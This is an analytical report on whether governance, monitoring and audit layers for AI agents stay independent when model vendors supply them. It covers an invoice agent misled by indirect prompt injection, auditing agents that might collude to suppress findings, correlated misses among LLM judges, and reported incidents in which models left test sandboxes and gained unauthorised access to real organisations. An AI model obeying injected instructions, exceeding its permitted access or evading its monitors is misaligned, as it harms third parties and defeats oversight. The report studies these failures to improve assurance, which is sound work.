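# Independence of AI governance and audit layers from model vendors

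## What is an AI governance layer, who supplies it, and what would make it independent?

An AI governance layer is the set of rules, checks, logs and reviews that controls what an AI model does in use and keeps a record of it. Ordinary software needs something similar, but AI agents have made the need more pressing. An agent is a system in which a language model receives a task in plain language and chooses which steps to take, which software tools to call and when to stop. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a quarterly report by reading customer records, opening the financial databases, fetching competitors' data from the web and emailing the result. It may take another route on the next run, so no one can verify its behaviour beforehand, and organisations check it while it works and review the records later.

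The company that sells a model sometimes also supplies its governance layer, and that company has an obvious interest in the model appearing well behaved. Whether this interest compromises the layer depends on what the layer has to do and for whom, and on what counts as an independent check.

### The parties, and who pays them

The *model vendor* develops the model and sells access to it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The *operator*, such as a bank, a hospital or a manufacturer's purchasing department, deploys the model for its own purposes. The operator also sets the *policy*, the written or coded rules for what the system may do and when it must stop or ask a person. The *layer supplier* provides the governance layer. This can be a model vendor, a separate company or the operator's own engineers, so the roles can overlap.

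A governance layer can be built in-house or supplied by a vendor, which may or may not have built the AI being governed. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, engineers inside companies had spent about eighteen months building their own checks when Anthropic added comparable features to its platform. One of these features evaluates an agent's work against a rubric the customer defines and corrects the work before returning it. Microsoft sells a layer called Agent 365 for agents built with its own AI and for its partners' agents (Microsoft, 2026), so the same product comes from the AI's vendor in some cases and from an outside supplier in others.

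Most of the money comes from the operator, which pays the vendor for the model and the layer supplier for the layer. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, costs $15 per user per month, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026). An operator that wants a *third-party audit*, an examination against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor runs the system, usually pays for that too. Ghanem (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observes that in most third-party audits of algorithms today the audited party pays the auditor. This makes the auditor financially dependent on the party it examines, as also happens when a vendor commissions an audit of itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose requiring the parties to disclose their financial ties and call for new ways of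 paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

The last group is the *affected people*, who feel the effects of the system's actions but have no contract with the vendor, operator or layer supplier, and neither choose nor pay them. For example, a small firm's staff might get their wages late because a customer's AI agent wrongly held up an invoice.

### An agent that checks invoices

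Ghanem gives the example of an AI agent in a purchasing department that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts without anyone approving each match. If the company ordered a hundred chairs, a hundred arrived and the supplier bills for a hundred at the agreed price, the invoice passes. If anything disagrees, the agent flags an exception and drafts a finding for people to act on.

Such an agent's checks can fail in three ways. First, a supplier may hide an instruction in a note telling the agent not to raise a flag, and the agent, which reads the note along with everything else, may obey. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. Second, the agent may miss a duplicate of a genuine invoice with altered payee details, so the company could pay twice, the second time into the wrong account. Third, the agent may flag everything it should, but someone at the operator may rewrite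 the exception log afterwards. Ghanem adds that if a second AI agent does the auditing, the two agents may secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

### Four jobs

A governance layer has four jobs in handling faults like these: preventing an action, detecting a fault, reporting it, and attesting to outsiders that the system behaved properly.

Prevention happens at an *enforcement point*, the place in the software where an action is allowed, blocked or sent to a person for a decision. In AgentBound, the design set out in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), every consequential action must pass an external checkpoint before it can change the target system. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a deployed system in which the agent presents a credential and makes a single call for authorisation. Both designs put the check outside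 the agent. Kaptein and colleagues explain that this matters because guardrails inside an agent run as part of its own code, so nobody can audit, update or enforce them separately, and an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. They call such guardrails self-regulation rather than governance.

An enforcement point also needs a record of what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step breaks the rules. Most existing controls leave out the earlier steps. An external email sent after a read of confidential data may be a leak, but inspecting either step alone would not show it. Similarly, in the purchasing department, a supplier's change of bank details and an invoice from that supplier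 two days later are each routine, but together they warrant review. Instructions in the agent's prompt make a bad sequence less likely but do not prevent it, while access permissions usually block a whole category of action regardless of what came before. The paper's argument is conceptual and it reports no experiments, so it does not establish how well anyone can write such policies in practice.

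Detection covers actions that the enforcement point allowed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act through a physical body, gives a governance layer several functions, including monitoring execution, interrupting it when something looks anomalous, and rolling back or recovering. For invoices, the equivalent might be a nightly search for pairs with the same amount and different payees.

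A team can find a fault and not report it, and this is more likely when the person responsible for the fault also approves the team's budget. Ghanem therefore treats the probability of disclosing a fault separately from the probability of detecting it, and assigns a higher probability of disclosure to checkers that are more independent of the party they check.

Attestation is for people such as customers, regulators and insurers, who cannot inspect the system and have little reason to take its owner's word. In AgentBound, the agent and the governance service both sign a receipt once the checkpoint has evaluated an action, and an outsider can later replay the decision from the material the receipt references. The system in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* exports a chain of records that a customer can verify without the supplier. Ghanem cautions that even the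 strongest technical attestation proves which code and configuration ran, not whether they behaved correctly. Receipts have the same limitation, so if the policy has no rule against duplicates, the receipt for the fraudulent invoice will still be valid.

Some of these jobs call for different suppliers. Prevention has to run inside the operator's systems, where it can stop an action before it takes effect. Attestation is useful only if outsiders can rely on it without having to trust its provider. A product that combines the two may do one well and the other badly.

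### Checks during the run and audits afterwards

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for enforcing a rule in the running system: the event can be observed before it happens, the rule is clear enough to decide the case, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. Rules that meet these conditions go to a runtime layer of action checks, approval gates and containment. Telemetry, audits, incident review and attestation form a separate assurance layer, and ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to people by default.

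The rule "Never pass the same invoice number twice" qualifies easily, but "Disregard notes that try to manipulate you" does not, because deciding what counts as manipulation requires judgement. An enforcement point that monitors only the agent's actions will not detect a person rewriting the exception log.

Somebody also has to examine the system from outside its daily operation. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor can examine matters that never pass through a checkpoint, such as who has permission to edit the log, who wrote the policy, and whether the policy was sound.

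An audit conclusion that was correct when it was made can become misleading within days or weeks if the vendor updates the model or the operator rewrites a prompt or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when a key one no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This monitoring is similar to what a runtime layer does, but it does not by itself stop anything. Their proposal covers only companies that develop the most advanced models, but audits of organisations that only deploy those models become outdated for the same reasons.

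### Three kinds of independence

Under auditors' professional codes, independence concerns people and money, and an auditor either has it or lacks it. Ghanem finds this too coarse for AI agents and divides independence into three properties, each graded from 0 to 3.

*Principal independence*, which the professional codes already cover, is the degree to which the checker is free of control and payment by the party it checks. *Substrate independence* is the degree to which the checker shares no model, tools or hosting with the system it checks. Ghanem uses "substrate" for all the technical components on which a system's behaviour depends: the model family and version, the fine-tuning data, the connectors to other software, the guardrails and the hosting. If the checker and the system share a component, a flaw in it can cause both to miss the same problem. *Evidence independence* is the degree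 to which the party being checked could not have altered the records unnoticed. Ghanem counts the system's provider and its host among those who might alter them.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the checker? | Substrate: what does the checker share with the system? | Evidence: what does the opinion rest on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
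| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Less than at grade 0, but still the tools; also the highest grade possible where either side withholds details of its components | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays | Neither the model's vendor nor the tools | Signed records of tool calls, in a log with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
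| 3 | A body that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | As little as possible: models from several vendors, plus a fixed-rule program for the checks that matter most, with all components disclosed and verifiable | Records from a protected environment that certifies which code ran, or a proof of what the model computed |

An audit reports all three numbers, and its overall grade is the lowest of them, min(*P*, *S*, *E*), because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one of the three. A captured auditor will sign any opinion, an auditor on the same substrate as the agent misses what the agent misses, and altered records will support whatever account the person who altered them prefers. If the grade were an average, a high score for one property could hide a zero for another.

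Suppose that a regulator appoints and pays an auditor to examine the purchasing agent, and gives the auditor an enforceable right of access. The auditor then runs the agent's own model, with the same tools and hosting, on the agent's monthly statement of its exceptions. This arrangement scores 3 for principal, 0 for substrate and 0 for evidence, so it scores 0 overall. The statement omits both the exception that the hidden instruction suppressed and the duplicate invoice, because the agent flagged neither. Even if the auditor had asked for the original documents, the same model would probably have followed the same hidden instruction. Ghanem gives calculated detection rates for this tendency. If someone has rewritten the exception log, nothing in the statement links it to the log's earlier contents. The regulator's mandate, which is probably the first thing an outsider would look at, corrects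 none of these three faults.

Ghanem applies the same scale when the auditor is an AI agent, but requires a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion to issue it. The questions behind the scale apply equally well to a governance layer: who controls it, what it shares with the model, and who could have tampered with its logs.

This scale is a proposal, not an accepted standard, and Ghanem has considerable reservations about it. The grades show order, not quantity, so a 2 for evidence is not equivalent to a 2 for substrate, and relabelling one scale could change the overall grade. The lowest-grade rule also discards information. In Ghanem's calculations, which use assumed values rather than measurements, an internal team that scores 1, 3, 3 does better than an arrangement that scores 2, 2, 2, despite its lower overall grade. Ghanem therefore asks auditors to publish all three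 numbers and treats the single grade as a summary. The rule seems better at exposing a hollow audit than at ranking two decent ones. Ghanem says auditors who would earn a 3 for principal independence "barely exist", and the only outside application of the scale so far comes from a verification infrastructure provider that graded itself.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system, whether the developer, the deployer or a third party does the work. It says that the technical standards for AI systems and for those who assure them are still developing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception.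 They say that current practice reaches the first level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible. Their levels depend mainly on how deep the auditor's access is and how much the auditor verifies directly, whereas Ghanem's grades depend on the checker's ties to the organisation it checks, so a single audit could receive both a level and a grade.

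## Is a governance layer compromised because the model's own vendor supplies it?

A bank that buys a model and its governance layer from the same company depends on that company to catch its own model's mistakes. The case against this arrangement is short:

1. The vendor loses revenue or reputation when its layer blocks the model or reports a fault in it.
2. The vendor decides what data reaches the layer, where the alarm thresholds lie and when any of this changes.
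3. The customer cannot check the layer's work.
4. Therefore the customer learns little when the layer reports nothing.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is true only of some faults and some products.

### What the vendor stands to lose

A vendor that supplies the governance layer for its own model has the most reason to suppress a report when the model itself has failed. For example, if a purchasing agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's note, a report of the fault embarrasses the vendor. A report that an employee rewrote the exception log embarrasses only the operator, so the vendor has little reason to suppress it beyond not wanting to annoy a customer. If the agent misses a duplicate invoice, the vendor's incentive is somewhere in between, because it can say that the operator's policy had no rule against duplicates.

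Revenue gives a vendor less reason than reputation to make the layer lenient. Vendors commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes, so blocking an agent's payment costs them almost nothing, and may even earn them more if the agent tries again. The greater risk to a vendor is that a customer sees so many blocks that it abandons the project or changes models. But the layer is itself a product. Microsoft charges separately for Agent 365, and customers who pay for a check expect it to find something. A vendor that sells security tests may even profit from finding many faults, so long as they look like faults in the customer's application.

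### What the vendor controls

OpenAI sells a platform called Frontier on which companies build and run agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the platform as partly meant to ensure that each agent has appropriate guardrails and access to data. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a startup whose software tests AI applications, partly by attacking them, and would build the technology into Frontier. It plans automated tests for prompt injection, data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of policy, linked to the process of fixing the problems they find. Frontier would also produce reports and traces that document the tests and help customers meet compliance requirements. A customer would then get the agent, its tests and the record of those tests from one company.

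The announcement left the purchase subject to the usual closing conditions. Promptfoo's project page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI, so the deal seems to have closed. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. The project page also lists Anthropic as a user. These customers had chosen a testing tool that no model vendor owned, and the sale made OpenAI its owner without their having a say. OpenAI may buy more firms of this kind. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* cites unnamed people who say that OpenAI is in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software.

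A vendor that owns the layer also decides when it changes. In June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its product for scoring a model's outputs against set criteria, and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. OpenAI's migration guide tells customers to recreate their prompts, test cases and scoring rules by hand. OpenAI warns that scores based on similarity may differ after the move, and advises customers to validate any recreated grader before relying on it, especially if a language model does the grading. A customer who had tracked an agent's scores for a year would have a break in that record on a date OpenAI chose.

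Nothing in the guide suggests that OpenAI made the change to hide poor results, and the change gave customers more control over their tests. Evals kept the tests and results in OpenAI's dashboard. Promptfoo keeps the tests in a configuration file that customers can store with their own code and run on their own machines.

Control can also be divided between vendor and customer from the start. In the Anthropic feature that Thoughtworks describes, the customer sets the standard by writing the rubric, but Anthropic still runs the judge. A customer who receives only the corrected work cannot tell how often the agent got things wrong at first.

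### Whether the customer can check

Promptfoo is also a good example of a vendor's layer that customers can check. Its code is open under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. According to Promptfoo, evaluations run on the user's own machine and work with any provider's models. Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting a range of providers. If OpenAI weakened a test that its own models tend to fail, an engineer could find the change by comparing two versions of the code.

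However, the licence covers only the published code and gives customers no right to inspect what OpenAI builds around it inside Frontier. Customers can read the code to check the tests, but not to find out whether an alarm raised in the vendor's data centre ever reached them.

Ghanem's separation of detecting a fault from disclosing it helps to put a value on silence. Let *p* be the probability that a month contains a serious fault, *d* the probability that the layer detects it, and *q* the probability that the customer hears of a fault once the layer has detected it. If the layer raises no false alarms, the probability that a month without a report contained a fault is

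*p*(1 − *dq*) / (1 − *pdq*).

Suppose, for illustration, that one month in ten contains a fault and that the layer detects nine faults in ten. If the customer hears about every detected fault, a month with no reported faults still has about a 1% chance of containing one. If the customer hears about half of them, the chance is nearly 6%, and if the customer hears about none, it stays at 10%. A customer who doesn't know what share of detected faults the vendor reports therefore can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 10%, even if the vendor reports them all.

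A customer has more reason than usual to believe a vendor's governance layer when it reports that the vendor's own model obeyed a hidden instruction, because the report goes against the vendor's interest.

### A conflict of interest is not yet a biased result

A vendor that supplies the governance layer for its own model has a conflict of interest, even if every engineer on the product is scrupulous. Anyone can establish this by reading the contract and asking who gains from a clean report. Showing that the layer is biased requires evidence about its results, for example that it overlooks mistakes by the vendor's own models more often than the same mistakes by a rival's. To test for this, someone has to plant the same faults in agents built on different models and count how many the layer reports for each.

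Critics of vendor-supplied governance layers mostly argue from structure, and vendors from their good intentions, so neither side has so far given buyers a measured rate of bias. Even without evidence of bias, a buyer has a reason to act on the conflict of interest, much as a court replaces a judge who owns shares in one of the parties without first proving that the judge would rule unfairly. The buyer loses little by choosing another supplier's layer if it is equally good, but loses more if the vendor's layer can detect things that no other layer can.

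### Is governing oneself a contradiction?

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that an organisation cannot govern itself. If so, no evidence of bias is needed to reject a vendor's governance of its own model. Sawaf accepts that some activities can be self-directed, since a selfie is still a photograph, but argues that refereeing, licensing, auditing and adjudicating cannot, because their authority has to come from outside the party being judged. A football team that officiates its own match, for example, has no referee. Sawaf holds that the same is true of governance, and concludes that most of what AI companies call governance is safety engineering.

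A technical argument supports the conceptual one. An AI system that checks its own outputs against its own principles cannot verify that its checking is sound, even if it never makes a mistake, because anything that corrupted the system would also corrupt the check. Sawaf answers the objection that an internal check might still be extremely good by distinguishing capability from legitimacy, which depends on whether others can independently verify claims about what the check did.

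The paper's main illustration is a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's plan to let age-verified users generate adult content. Safety staff warned against the plan, and the company went ahead. Sawaf does not treat the case as evidence, since it comes from a single report. Better detection would not have fixed this failure, because the warning reached the people who made the decision and nothing obliged them to follow it.

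Internal controls are common in other industries and are the obvious test of the claim. In a well-run accounts department, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment, and internal auditors check that people follow this rule. They all work for the same company, yet the rule prevents a good deal of fraud. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace internal audit as a discipline to the 1930s and call it standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

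Sawaf answers that institutions that describe themselves as self-governing in fact divide authority among separate roles and work under outside oversight. This is a fair answer, but it makes the claim much weaker. If separate roles and outside oversight can make internal control respectable, they could do the same for a vendor's governance layer. The argument then counts against a vendor that is accountable to nobody, but leaves open how much outside oversight a vendor's layer needs.

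Sawaf cites drug approval and bank supervision as fields that no longer let companies judge themselves. But drug companies run and pay for most of the clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates, and the international Basel rules allow large banks, with their supervisor's permission, to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In both fields the company produces much of the evidence, and an outside regulator with the power to refuse approval examines it. These precedents support putting an outside judge over the vendor's layer, but not forbidding vendors to build one.

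The technical argument also conflates having the same owner with having the same components, which Ghanem's scale treats separately. Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator and the system fail independently. A vendor could write a fixed rule against paying the same invoice number twice, and that rule would still work if a hidden note misled the model. A second copy of the model would be a much worse safeguard, though it would take experiments to find out how much worse.

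Sawaf proposes replacing current arrangements with a separate judgement layer between the AI system and its users. Everything passing between them in either direction would go through this layer. A body outside the operator's chain of authority would run it, and governments would write its substantive rules. The entity operating the AI system could not produce, host or maintain the layer. In this report's terms, that would rule out a layer built by a bank for itself as well as one supplied by a vendor, and few operators will welcome the restriction. Sawaf does not settle which bodies would run the layer or how they would get their authority, and leaves the technical design to a later paper. This is a serious gap because Sawaf's main objection to existing regulation is that it depends on the provider's cooperation, and someone would still have to make providers send their traffic through the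 new layer.

The paper also counts a framework as successful only if it can handle the full range of problems, from a harmful answer to a single user to an AI system taking serious action that no human approved. Every framework the paper examines fails, including the EU's AI Act and independent auditing. This test is little help to an operator choosing between two imperfect layers. The distinction between capability and legitimacy is more useful, and it does not depend on the rest of the argument.

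### The vendor's case

The vendor's best argument, which Sawaf concedes, is that only the developer has deep visibility into the model. An outside layer can usually examine the agent's messages and its calls to other software, but the vendor can also examine the model's intermediate reasoning and internal computations. When a supplier's note tells the purchasing agent not to raise a flag, those traces may show the agent reading the note and deciding to comply, while an outside layer has only an invoice that passed. Webster and D'Angelo gave a similar reason for selling Promptfoo to OpenAI, saying it could offer them research access to the models and the systems that run them.

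Vendors can also move faster. They know before anyone else when a model is about to change, so they can prepare the layer for the new version, and when they discover an attack on one customer, they can block it for all the others. A vendor's layer may also better protect sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues rate fully outsourcing audit work as the riskiest choice for information security, because the developer must either let sensitive material leave the company or restrict the auditors until their work loses much of its value.

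The formula for silence shows that better access can largely make up for a conflict of interest, at least on paper. Suppose the vendor's layer detects nine faults in ten but reports only half of those, while an independent layer detects half of all faults and reports every one it detects. After a month without reports, the probability of an unreported fault is nearly 6% with the vendor's layer and just over 5% with the independent one. If the vendor's layer detected every fault, the two probabilities would be equal.

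A vendor's access to its own model favours a vendor-supplied governance layer only while outsiders lack the same access, and whether they get it is largely the vendor's choice. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the reasoning traces of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which Apollo and three other organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The vendor's view of its model is a reason to include it in the checking, but not to make it the only checker.

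Vendors can add that they have a reputation to protect and may be liable for what goes wrong. A company that sells a safety check and hides a fault will look far worse if the fault comes out than if it had reported it at once. This deterrent is weaker when the fault is unlikely to come out. Someone reconciling the accounts will probably find a duplicate payment, but a confidential figure mistakenly included in an email to a competitor may never come to light. Liability depends on the contract, and the small firm whose staff waited for their wages has no contract with the vendor.

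### An audit function inside the developer

A developer could reduce the conflict of interest without relying on outsiders by separating the people who check from the people who build and sell. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, set up an internal audit function. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of upcoming audits for the board to approve. The function would report directly to the board, so a product manager could not block a finding before it reached the board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to consider the idea, because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

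The developer then has to choose what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels, each with a blind side:

| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | What they cannot establish from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and the filters that should block harmful outputs | Quickly, as attackers find new ways round the safeguards | Whether anyone could steal the model |
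| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents | More slowly | How often the model misbehaves in the first place |
| Governance | The board's oversight, release decisions and the handling of objections | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

The system level matters most for a governance layer because it covers whether the logs capture the relevant events and whether anybody acts on an alarm. But auditors would also need the governance level to learn who may lower an alarm threshold and whether anyone can object. Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax to show why formal oversight is not enough. Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies but still left known vulnerabilities open until attackers used them.

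Staffing involves a similar compromise. Employees know the systems and can see secret material on site, but outsiders may say that the company is auditing itself, and engineers who move into audit may end up examining controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and brings experience from other clients, but it knows less about the developer's systems and may also be selling the developer advice or tools. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who brings in outside specialists as needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

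Audits are harder to time for AI developers than for banks. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would occur between audits. They suggest more frequent audits of whatever changes fastest, quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks after unexpected events, and automated monitoring where the company can afford it. They also expect auditors to have all the information they need. If the developer withholds technical material, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

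All this would make it harder for managers to bury a finding, but the board could still do so, and it has its own interest in the company's sales. An operator who uses the vendor's layer would learn nothing from the audit unless the vendor chose to publish it. Ghanem's scale has no exact place for such a team, which works in the same organisation as the people it checks but has a separate reporting line. The proposal is a careful list of options, but Gomez and colleagues have no results from a developer that has tried them. They find little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covers the whole organisation.

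### How two vendors handled their own incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

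The tests came from Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. In each, the model had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the machines and left them online. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company whose internet domain matched the name, and used weak passwords and unprotected entry points to reach a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model got into a third organisation but stopped once it identified the system as real, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*.

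The earliest incidents dated from April. According to Financial Express, Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its account on 30 July, the Thursday before the report in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic therefore took at least 12 weeks to find the earliest breaches and another three days to tell the victims. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about those two for some time.

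Anthropic was slow to detect the problem, even though it had every reason to want good information. It disclosed the problem fairly quickly, despite having a reason to hold back. One would not expect this pattern from the conflict-of-interest argument. Irregular's independence did not help with detection, since neither company knew of the misconfiguration until Anthropic added further monitoring.

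This single case is only limited evidence in Anthropic's favour. A rival had just made a similar admission, so Anthropic risked less than usual by making its own. The count of three breaches comes from Anthropic's own review. Above all, the public hears only of the incidents that companies disclose, so nobody can tell from published cases what share of incidents stays hidden.

OpenAI reportedly handled another incident more slowly. It reportedly learned in August that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, the government waited at least ten days, and perhaps as many as forty. A company may need some of that time to work out what happened. The dates alone don't show whether the delay came from a slow investigation or from reluctance, but in either case OpenAI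 decided when the government would find out.

Both cases concern how vendors supervise their own models, and neither tests a governance layer that a vendor sells to customers. They are still relevant because relying on such a layer assumes that the vendor will notice when its model does something wrong and promptly tell whoever needs to know. Anthropic failed to notice a problem for months, and OpenAI may have been slow to report one.

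### A verdict for each job

Vendor ownership does the least harm when the layer's job is to block forbidden actions. An operator can attempt a forbidden payment, for example, and see whether the layer blocks it, and vendors gain little by letting such payments through. A vendor's layer is a reasonable choice for this job if the operator writes the policy, keeps a copy of it and repeats the test after every update. These precautions are needed because the vendor can still change or remove a control.

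The vendor's access to the model is an advantage in detecting faults, so an operator who refuses the vendor's layer on principle may catch fewer of them. The Anthropic case suggests, however, that access doesn't guarantee discovery. An operator can use the vendor's layer as one of several detectors, but should take a lack of alerts as evidence that there is no fault only for the kinds of fault the layer has caught when the operator planted them.

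The conflict of interest does the most damage in reporting, particularly when the vendor's own model is at fault. The operator can believe an alarm from the vendor but shouldn't assume that no alarms means no faults. Much of the problem disappears if the layer sends its raw records to the operator and the vendor at the same time, because the vendor can't then choose which alarms the operator hears about. If every report has to pass through the vendor first, the layer is compromised for reporting, even if the vendor has never withheld one.

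Attestation is the one job a vendor cannot do alone. A vendor's word gives a customer, regulator or insurer very little assurance about its model, however good its checks are, and Sawaf's distinction between capability and legitimacy holds here. The vendor can supply signed records and open its systems to inspection, but someone else has to examine them and sign the conclusion.

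## Does a checker built on the same model miss the same faults?

An operator that buys its governance layer from a separate company avoids the vendor's conflict of interest, but the layer may still run on the vendor's model. A checker that reads an agent's work for meaning usually needs a language model, and its supplier may use the same one as the agent. A hidden note that misleads the purchasing agent may then mislead the checker too, even though neither company wants that. The second check is worth having only if it misses different faults from the first.

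### How much a second check adds

Let pA be the probability that the agent misses a fault and pB the probability that the checker misses it. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If their miss rates are equal, r is 1 when they miss exactly the same faults. Ghanem uses the standard formula:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

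The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to the correlation. If each misses 10% of faults, the square root comes to 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | about 5% | about 50% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

The last column matters most to an operator, who needs the checker only for the faults that get past the agent. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its checker catches nine faults in ten, but it might still catch only half of the faults that get past the agent.

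Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. Survey statisticians have a formula for discounting answers from people who resemble each other, and it also works for reviewers. If every pair among n reviewers has correlation r, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. However many reviewers the operator adds at that correlation, the total never exceeds 1/r, which is about 2.3.

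This effective number describes how much an average of the reviewers' opinions steadies as reviewers are added, but not the probability that all nine miss the same fault. Ghanem compares two statistical models that agree on how often one reviewer misses a fault and how often both reviewers in a pair miss it. In the first, there are some faults that no reviewer can catch, and about 4.6% of faults are missed by all nine. In the second, faults range smoothly from easy to hard, and 0.9% are missed by all nine. Data on pairs cannot show which model is right, so a test has to include at least three reviewers.

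### Nine judges, about two votes

Ghanem inferred the figure of 0.44 from an experiment on language-model judges, which grade text or answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

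The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli repeated the exercise on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, and measured a correlation of 0.440, almost exactly what Ghanem inferred.

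Kohli estimates that shared difficulty, such as ambiguity in the sentence pairs, explains only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main test, or 13.5% with finer categories of difficulty. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Panels of human labellers were equivalent to roughly four to six, though this estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable.

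Newer models do no better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Larger panels don't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on questions like those in the first experiment.

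More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern across two large collections of multiple-choice results, measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. According to Kohli, this happens about 60% of the time on some tests. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations among leading models than among small *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question barely changed the result on RewardBench, and the experiment does not identify the cause.

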